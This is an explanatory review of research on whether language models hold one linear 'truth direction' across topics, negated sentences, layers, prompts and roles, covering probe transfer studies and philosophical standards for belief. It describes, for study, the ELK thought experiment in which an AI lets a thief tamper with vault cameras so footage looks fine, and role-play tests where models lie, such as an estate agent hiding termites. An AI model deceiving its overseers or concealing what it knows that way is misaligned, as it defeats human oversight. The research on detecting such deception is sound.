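# Evidence on whether language models share one truth representation across topics and contexts

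## What it would mean for a language model to have one representation of truth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Predicting well requires a lot of information about the world, and researchers have tried to read that information directly from the network's internal numbers instead of relying on its answers. Some of this work looks for an internal pattern that separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. If one such pattern worked the same way for geography and medicine, and in French and English, people could check a model's answers against it. Experiments so far have given mixed results. In some, a single pattern separates true from false statements on many topics. In others, the model's answers, and sometimes the internal pattern too, change with the wording of a question or the character the model is playing.

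### Activations and layers

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two steps at each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then reworks each token's list on its own. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", attention adds information from the earlier words to the list for "in". The model uses the final version of that list to compute the probability of every possible next token, and should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

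An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Most studies in this field take activations from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer adds to and passes to the next. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

One can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the usual working assumption that the model encodes features of the text as directions in this space. The further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly that feature applies. A truth direction would have true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other.

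### Probes, AUROC and transfer

A linear probe is about the simplest tool that could find such a direction. A researcher collects activations for statements whose truth is known, then fits one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant:

score = w·a + b

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The product w·a is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

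If an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, the fitting might give a truth direction w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. If "Paris is in France" produces the activation (1.2, 0.3, 0.8), its score is 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.0. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), its score is 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.0. Many probes also pass the score through an S-shaped function to get a probability, which turns 2.0 into 0.88 and −1.0 into 0.27.

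Linear probes are deliberately crude. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, point out that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by learning complicated boundaries that match no direction in the model. A linear probe succeeds only if the model already stores the information in a simple form, so it can miss information stored in other forms.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 2.0 and 0.4, and two false ones score −1.0 and 0.9, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe has the order backwards, so the information is present but the sign is wrong. AUROC depends only on order, so the constant b does not affect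 it. If every score on a new topic rose by 5, the AUROC would stay the same, but the probe would classify nearly every statement as true.

Goel and her co-authors' experiment illustrates both layers and AUROC, though their probes looked for an inserted error rather than truth in general. They gave five model variants chains of arithmetic, some with a wrong intermediate result, and trained probes to distinguish the chains with an error from those without. Before the first layer, the last token's activation contained no information about the error, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5. After one layer, it was about 0.4 higher, because attention had brought in information from earlier in the chain. At the best layer, it exceeded 0.98.

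Transfer is how well a probe trained on one set of statements, such as ones about cities, works on another, such as ones about animals. It matters because a probe can learn any feature that happens to separate its training examples. High accuracy on more statements of the same kind therefore doesn't show that the probe detects truth rather than something that correlates with truth in those statements.

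### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI in charge of the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people.

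A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a false image on the camera, so that the footage looks perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows in such cases, including what its overseers cannot check.

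An obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and his co-authors show that two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates the AI's own model of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers are identical in the simple situations, so the training can't distinguish them. If the human labellers make a mistake, the training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The two reporters' answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and nobody can supply the correct label in those cases.

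Translating can also be difficult, because the predictor may have no entry for "where the diamond is". It may instead track what occupies each point in space, so the translator has to search those points and convert the result into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, describes the core difficulty as learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The worked example uses a tidy network of probabilities, and Christiano and his co-authors expect real models to be messier.

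A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and it has the same ambiguity. People label the statements it is trained on, so the direction it finds may represent "true" or "what people would accept as true".

### Shared readout and single belief state

"One representation of truth" can mean two things, and studies often conflate them. A model has a shared readout if it records truth in a consistent enough format that one way of reading it from the activations works across topics and contexts. In the toy example, the same w separates true from false statements about both rivers and enzymes. A model has a single belief state if the content of the record is consistent, meaning that the model holds one verdict or degree of belief on each claim and keeps it across wordings, languages and roles unless it gets new evidence.

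A model can have a shared readout without stable verdicts, or stable verdicts without a shared readout. Suppose a probe scores "Your birth sign shapes your temperament" at −1.0 in an ordinary conversation and at 2.0 when a prompt has the model write as an astrologer. If the probe correctly picks up what the model treats as true in each setting, the model uses the same readout in both but reaches different verdicts. Now suppose another model represents the truth of statements about cities along one direction and the truth of sums along a direction at right angles to it. A probe for cities would do no better than chance on sums. Yet the model might treat 7 + 5 = 12 as true in every language and every role, in which case its beliefs would be stable despite being represented in two formats.

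This makes some results hard to interpret. When a change of context reverses a probe's score on a claim, either the model's verdict has changed or only the code has. (Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips with the subject matter as a different decoding scheme, even if the same dimension carries the information.) One way to tell which has changed is to test claims that the new context gives no reason to revise. If "Paris is in France" keeps its positive score in the astrologer's conversation and only the astrological claims move, a changed verdict is the better explanation. If every claim flips, a reversed code becomes more likely, although a character who denies everything would produce the same pattern.

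The clause about new evidence is hard to apply because a prompt is evidence as well as setting. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another AI model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, and concluded that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In scenarios from MASK, a test of honesty that assigns models fictional jobs, Gemini almost always returned to its own identity when a follow-up told it to stop role-playing. A model that accepts what it is told about its own name has not obviously broken the rule for a single belief state, because the prompt is evidence about something it has few other ways to check.

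### Four standards for a belief representation

A direction must do more than separate true statements from false ones to count as a belief. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the verdicts to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. They argue that the reason to credit a model with beliefs at all is that true beliefs would help explain its success. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled, unambiguous statements, where truth coincides with properties such as "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". High accuracy therefore can't show whether the verdicts track truth or one of these other properties, which is another form of the human simulator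 problem.

Coherence requires a model's verdicts to fit together. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and it should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing whether the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that believes it is even should disbelieve that it is odd. Coherence alone is not enough to identify what a model believes, however, because a representation of what most people believe may be roughly coherent too.

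Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is partly for the convenience of the people decoding the model. A model might track truth piecemeal, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Whether a model meets the standard could also change with better tools. If the truth of more complex sentences shows up at later layers in a predictable way, a method that looks in the right layer each time would still count as uniform.

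The use standard requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. To test this, researchers alter the activation and observe the model's behaviour. In one of the paper's illustrations, they would push the representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and then see whether the model still picks the cheaper of two record players. The standard is needed because a probe can find information that does not govern what the model does. In the arithmetic study by Goel and her co-authors, probes detected the planted error almost perfectly, but the same signal was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

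Of the four, uniformity comes closest to a shared readout. Coherence covers only the part of a single belief state that concerns rewording. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should stay stable over time, including within a conversation, but leave the matter open. None of the four standards covers roles, so a model whose verdicts depended on the character it was playing could meet all of them inside each role. Accuracy and use settle the more basic questions of whether the probe has found truth and whether the model relies on it. A direction that failed on both could still transfer well from topic to topic, but it would not show what the model believes.

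### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that the model stores a single judgment of whether each claim is true, and its answers vary because of later influences, such as random word choice, an instruction to play a part, or training that rewards agreement with the user. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test a statistical version of this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. For each case, they infer one number, the model's degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to 16 different prompts. It predicts them well for the most capable models they tested. Because they used only the models' outputs, their result doesn't show how the models represent belief internally.

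Beliefs might instead depend on context or role. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity the beliefs would belong to: the model as a whole, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a persona, meaning the character it writes as. If they belong to personas, the assistant and the astrologer can hold different beliefs while sharing the same weights, and "what does the model believe?" has no single answer. It therefore matters whether a model in a role believes what it says or is only acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realized it. If the model is merely playing the role, its internal judgment of what is true stays the same, as one would expect if it had a single representation of truth.

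Another possibility is that a model might have separate mechanisms for different topics or formats, with nothing to reconcile them. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found hints of this in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by comparing the models' answers with the output of probes. Confident contradictions, with the probe right and the answer wrong, were rare on two of the three datasets. More often, either the probe or the model was unsure, or each did better on different questions. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe was right 88.6% of the time, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so the answers contained information that the probe lacked. This is consistent with separate mechanisms, though a linear probe that captured only part of a single representation would produce the same gain.

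A language model may also have no beliefs, only dispositions to answer. Smith and his co-authors describe the limiting case, a giant table that stores a reply to every question. Its replies might look like those of a believer or a liar, but no probe of its entries could find a common mark of either. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion about some models for a different reason. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas training on text alone shapes a model's internal states only for predicting text. Such states can carry information about the world without being beliefs, as tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife. Further training that rewards truthfulness can, on their account, turn these states into beliefs. Their argument concerns what counts as a belief, not what probes will find, so a pure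 text predictor could have a very clean truth direction and still have no beliefs.

The word "only" also needs care. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have suitable dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. On this view, a model with orderly enough dispositions has beliefs, whatever is inside it. The hypothesis is distinct only if the dispositions are disjointed, so that the reply to one wording does little to predict the reply to the next and no internal state links them. The last row of the table uses this version of the hypothesis.

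| Hypothesis | Transfer of a truth probe across topics | Internal signal when the answer changes | Whether errors recur across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, variable output | Good if the store has one format; otherwise uneven | Stays put unless new evidence has arrived | Yes, in every role, apart from random noise |
| Beliefs that depend on context or role | Can be good, even between roles | Moves with the answer when the role changes; stays put under mere rewording | Yes within a role; different errors in different roles |
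| Patchwork of local stores | Good within a topic or format, uneven between them | Depends on which store the probe reads and which one produced the answer | Only while the wordings reach the same store |
| Only dispositions to answer | Poor, except where statements share surface features | No stable signal beyond traces of the coming answer | Little, except for errors common in the training text |

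The transfer column only partly distinguishes these possibilities. A single store and role-dependent beliefs can both produce excellent transfer, because both are compatible with a shared readout. Good transfer also does not rule out additional directions that serve only one domain. Poor transfer is ambiguous too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe trained on one domain may pick up a blend of a general truth direction and directions specific to that domain. That blend can fail on other domains even though the general direction exists.

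The model's internal state when its answer changes is more informative, because this is where a single store of beliefs would differ from beliefs that depend on the model's role. It is also harder to measure, because the probe has to remain valid in the new context, and a reversal in how the model encodes truth can look like a reversal in what it believes.

Errors are stronger evidence of a single store of facts than correct answers are. Two separate stores built from the same encyclopaedia would both contain the right capital of France, but they would be much less likely to contain the same odd mistake. If a model gives the same peculiar wrong date for a battle in five different phrasings, it probably has that date recorded somewhere. Popular myths are weaker evidence, since separate stores could each have acquired them from the same text.

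A model could also fit different rows for different topics. It could keep facts about geography in a single store while the prompt determines what it believes about its own name, as appears to have happened with Gemini when its instructions called it Qwen.

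## Truth probes tested on new topics and sentence forms

Researchers usually test for a shared readout by measuring how well probes transfer. In early tests, probes transferred well when only the topic changed and poorly when the new statements contained the word "not". Much of the later work is aimed at explaining that difference.

### Simple statements in the LLaMA-2 models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compiled datasets of short, uncontroversial statements that many later studies reuse. The statements in each set follow a template, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China" or "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (both false). Two sets contain comparisons between numbers. Others contain statements with "not" inserted, or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark tested three LLaMA-2 models, released by Meta in 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion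 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Before training any probes, they looked for where a model might represent whether a statement is true. They ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada", saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They measured how far each copy shifted the model from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. The effect was large at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They trained their probes on activations from the end of the statement because a summary of the whole claim would most naturally be there.

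The probes transferred well in the two larger models. After training only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, a probe correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations, which share neither subject nor sentence form with the training data. Probes trained on both "is in" and "is not in" statements about cities also did better on other data than probes trained only on the affirmative ones, mostly because they classified other negated statements more accurately.

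Marks and Tegmark also tried steering, because high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the truth direction. They gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement about a Spanish word, and added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the new statement. On their scale, 0 means the addition changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones.

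The effect depended on whether the direction came from logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe's weights, or from a mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean direction from statements about cities scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately using a direction that influences the model's answer much less than a nearby direction does.

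### Negation and the two-direction formula

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes could fail on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, on LLaMA 30b, an earlier Meta model. Probes trained on several topics worked fairly well on an unseen one, with 81% to 83% accuracy on general science facts, depending on the layer. When they changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

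Guessing would have scored about 50%, as would a probe that had lost the signal or had its threshold in the wrong place, so the lower figures suggest that the probe was partly ranking the statements backwards. More training data didn't help much. Probes trained on the affirmative version of every test fact, plus 550 labelled negations about companies, still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated science facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

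Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a more specific explanation. They proposed that an activation contains two truth-related directions, only one of which keeps its meaning when a sentence is negated:

activation = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

The mean is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true statements score higher than false ones when both are affirmative, but lower when both are negated.

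Suppose each activation has only two components, the mean is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2). The table compares the probe's scores for all four kinds of statement with the scores along t_G.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
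|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

The probe separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly, but it scores every false negated statement above every true one, an AUROC of 0. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this. The second coordinate then cancels in the averages, so the average true statement is (1, 0), the average false one is (−1, 0), and the difference between them lies along t_G.

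The affirmative probe learns t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement is at t_G − t_P, so its score is the squared length of t_G minus the squared length of t_P. The probe therefore transfers to negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, and if the two are equally long, it cannot tell them apart. Here t_P is twice as long as t_G, so the score is 1 − 4 = −3. With t_P = (0, 0.5), the score would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the probe would transfer.

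Bürger and colleagues tested this on real activations, mainly from the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on six topics in affirmative and negated form. True and false statements separated along t_G with an AUROC of 0.98 for both forms. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. The same pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families. Because the affirmative and negated statements cover the same facts, good separation on both also means that the signal mostly gives a claim and its negation opposite truth values, which is part of the coherence standard.

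They then built a classifier that scores a statement along t_G and adjusts the threshold for its polarity. On topics left out of training, its accuracy was 93.9%, about the same as ordinary logistic regression's 94.6%. They also tested both classifiers on role-play scenarios that sometimes gave the model a motive to lie. In one, it wrote as an estate agent who needed to sell a house with hidden termites. Although trained only on plain statements about topics such as cities and animals, the classifier separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 93.8% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression. The sample is small, and one author sorted the replies by hand, but the gap shows that two classifiers can do equally well on new topics and still differ on new kinds of text.

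The paper also acknowledges limits to the universality its title claims. The two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations after the researchers averaged out everything unrelated to truth, but only about 10% of the raw variation. When they removed both directions and trained a new probe on statements about cities, it still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so some of the truth-related information was specific to one topic. They infer that the space of truth directions has at least two dimensions, and that other kinds of sentences might reveal more.

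### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used 49 datasets to test whether broader training data keeps a probe from learning the wrong direction. (The hyperplane is the flat boundary on which a probe's score is zero.) They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 82% on held-out questions from the same set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, barely better than chance. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

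They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task left out of training: factual questions, sentence completion and summaries. Average accuracy rose to about 70% in LLaMA2-7b-chat and 77% in Mistral-7b, another small open model. The variety of datasets mattered much more than their size, since ten examples from each worked about as well as 800.

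These results favour a signal that many tasks share, but 70% accuracy is far below the near-perfect separation that probes achieve on simple statements. The probe also read the outputs of several attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism, from different layers. It could therefore have combined several partial signals, each useful for only some tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary layer activations instead, accuracy was at least three points lower. The probe may also have used a shortcut, because another language model wrote the false answers for many of the datasets. Any habit of style in those answers would help a probe identify them, whatever the topic.

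### Errors in a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on answers that four small Mistral and Llama models had written, rather than on dataset statements that a model only reads. Each answer was labelled right or wrong. The ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and puzzles about which person a pronoun refers to.

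Within one dataset, the probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one of the Mistral models, probing these tokens instead of the last one raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between datasets rarely beat a much simpler method that uses only the model's output, although most of the probes' AUROC values were still above 0.5, which had at first suggested a common signal. The simpler method finds the answer token to which the model gave the lowest score and treats a low score as a sign of error. The probes beat it mainly when transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific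 ways of encoding truth and no universal one.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. If a model had a general truth signal that influenced its word choice, the signal would also affect the output scores, so a probe for it might not outperform them. The comparison shows that the transferred probes usually added no information beyond the output. This seriously limits their use for catching errors that can't be detected from the output, but a shared readout could still exist.

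The labels are a further complication because they record whether an answer is correct, not whether the model treats it as correct. If a model firmly holds a false date for a battle, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score the wrong answer as true, and the experiment would count this as a probe error. Such cases occurred when Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, with some questions drawing the same wrong answer at least half the time. Probes distinguished this group from the rest with AUROC values of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many scattered answers. A probe that mostly tracks how settled the model is on an answer would produce this pattern.

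In other cases the signal seemed more accurate than the model's answer. When a trivia probe chose among the 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model gave the right answer only occasionally. This fits the hypothesis of one store with variable output, but the result covers only the dataset the probe was trained on.

### More capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models rather than the probes caused the failures on negation. For each of six topics, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

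| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the choice of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, where simple probes can find them. In the two-direction formula, t_G is longer than t_P for more topics in the stronger models. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar with numbers. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. The threshold of 0.5 is low, though, since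 passing it shows only that the ranking was not reversed or random.

With Llama-3.1-8B, they also applied probes trained on simple statements, affirmative and negated, to question answering. The probes did better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, one of the trivia sets that Orgad and her co-authors used. On MMLU they outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. Wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt made hardly any difference, so the probes seemed to respond mainly to the final answer. On TriviaQA, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. Keeping only those that the probe scored as true, about four in five, raised the figure to 64%.

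These results look more optimistic than those of Orgad and her co-authors, but the two groups used different tests. Bao and his co-authors trained probes on a clean mixture of topics, including negations, and tested whether they beat chance. Orgad and her co-authors trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested whether they beat the model's own output scores, which is harder. A weak shared signal could be enough to pass only the easier test.

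### Layers, instructions and harder tasks

Most of these studies probe each model at only one layer, usually the one where true and false statements are furthest apart. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that results depend heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked true statements below false ones. By the middle layers, it ranked them correctly.

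The two-direction formula accounts for the change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%, so the ranking reversed. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P's share was falling. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition inside the model rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had noticed the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements began as opposites, then were at right angles, and finally lined up.

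This affects the comparison between strong and weak models, because Bao and his co-authors also used a single layer for each model. Some of the differences they attribute to capability could reflect how far each model had processed the sentence by that layer. But depth can't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the reversal should have been over, and their probes still did worse than chance on negated facts. This may be because their model was older or because their probes were more flexible.

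Adding an instruction to judge the statement also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions under the two formats were nearly at right angles. Differently worded instructions to judge a statement gave similar directions, so the task seems to matter more than the phrasing. Probes trained on each format separated true from false statements within that format, which suggests that the model still distinguished them but represented the difference in another way.

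Transfer between tasks sometimes improved when the prompt instructed the model to judge the statement. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred weakly to facts about cities in the plain format, but its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with the instruction. Replacing the instruction with a nonsense sentence of the same length also moved the probe's direction, though less, and did not improve transfer.

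Probes transfer less well to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues built statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city separately, had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain a usable signal, but along a different direction. The drop was already present with three cities. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so the researchers can't rule out that sentence length explains some of the drop.

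Results on arithmetic are harder to interpret. Probes did well on sums with one operation and poorly on sums with three, even when they had trained on three-operation sums. A model of this size may be unable to work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while only reading the statement. If the model hasn't judged whether the statement is true, a probe can't detect a judgment, and its failure is little evidence about whether the model represents its other judgments in the same way.

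### Truth, plausibility and common belief

Transfer across topics and sentence forms is good evidence that a model's activations contain a signal shared across these datasets, though that signal could still be something other than truth. The signal can't come from the probe alone. When Bao and his co-authors replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the AUROC of their probes on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

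The most obvious alternative explanation for a probe's success is that it tracks plausibility rather than truth, since true statements are often more predictable than false ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations (1 would be a perfect match). For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. A probe that tracked only plausibility would therefore tend to score false negated statements above true ones. This makes good transfer to negated statements stronger evidence that a probe tracks truth than good transfer to affirmative statements on another topic.

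Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes detect only plausibility by training probes on passages with no factual claim, half of which ended in a likely token and half in an unlikely one. These probes worked on affirmative Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so plausibility alone can't explain what truth probes detect. Their steering results separate truth from plausibility less clearly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from the passages scored 0.70 for getting the model to label false statements as true, not far below the 0.85 for the direction from the cities dataset. They steered only on affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and plausibility nearly coincide, so part of the apparent effect on the model's truth labels may have come from changing how natural the text seemed.

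It is harder to rule out that probes detect common belief rather than truth. Common beliefs are also roughly coherent, so testing probes on negated statements doesn't separate the two. Marks and Tegmark say their statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe, and Bao and colleagues expect their probes to detect an overlap of the two.

Methods that don't use labels don't solve the problem either. Contrast-consistent search, introduced by Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one high and one low. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties satisfy this rule, such as being both true and widely believed. When they ran the method on LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, it mostly detected the word "not". Its average output was 0.97 for affirmative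 statements and 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not they were true.

More varied training data can rule out some of the other properties a probe might track instead of truth, as negated statements ruled out plausibility. But the data can't include disputed claims, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example of whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, because nobody can label them with confidence. Popular misconceptions can partly make up for this, because a probe that tracks common belief would score them as true. But they can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks expert opinion, because experts supply the labels.

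## Whether truth directions from different domains are the same direction

When a probe fails in a new domain, the model may represent truth differently there, or the probe may have learned a mix of general and domain-specific directions. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing the directions from different domains and by removing directions from the activations to see what truth information remains.

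### Probes at nearly right angles

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models use separate representations of truth for different tasks. They had three small models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict the grades from the activation at the end of each answer. The probes transferred fairly well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs.

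Azizian and colleagues compared pairs of probes using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and the more similar pairs tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the activation's 3,584 numbers. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. The researchers conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that depend on the task and can't be reconciled.

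A cosine below 0.5 is a loose standard for "orthogonal". Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 would be far larger than expected by chance. The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because when several numbers in an activation carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different numbers to read the same signal.

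Directions with low cosines can also transfer well. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction for each of three tests: school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA. Each direction was the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. In five models, no pair of these directions had a cosine above 0.31. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the science and biology directions had an absolute value below 0.16. Yet using the science direction to pick biology answers was about 20 percentage points more accurate than picking the answers the model rated most probable.

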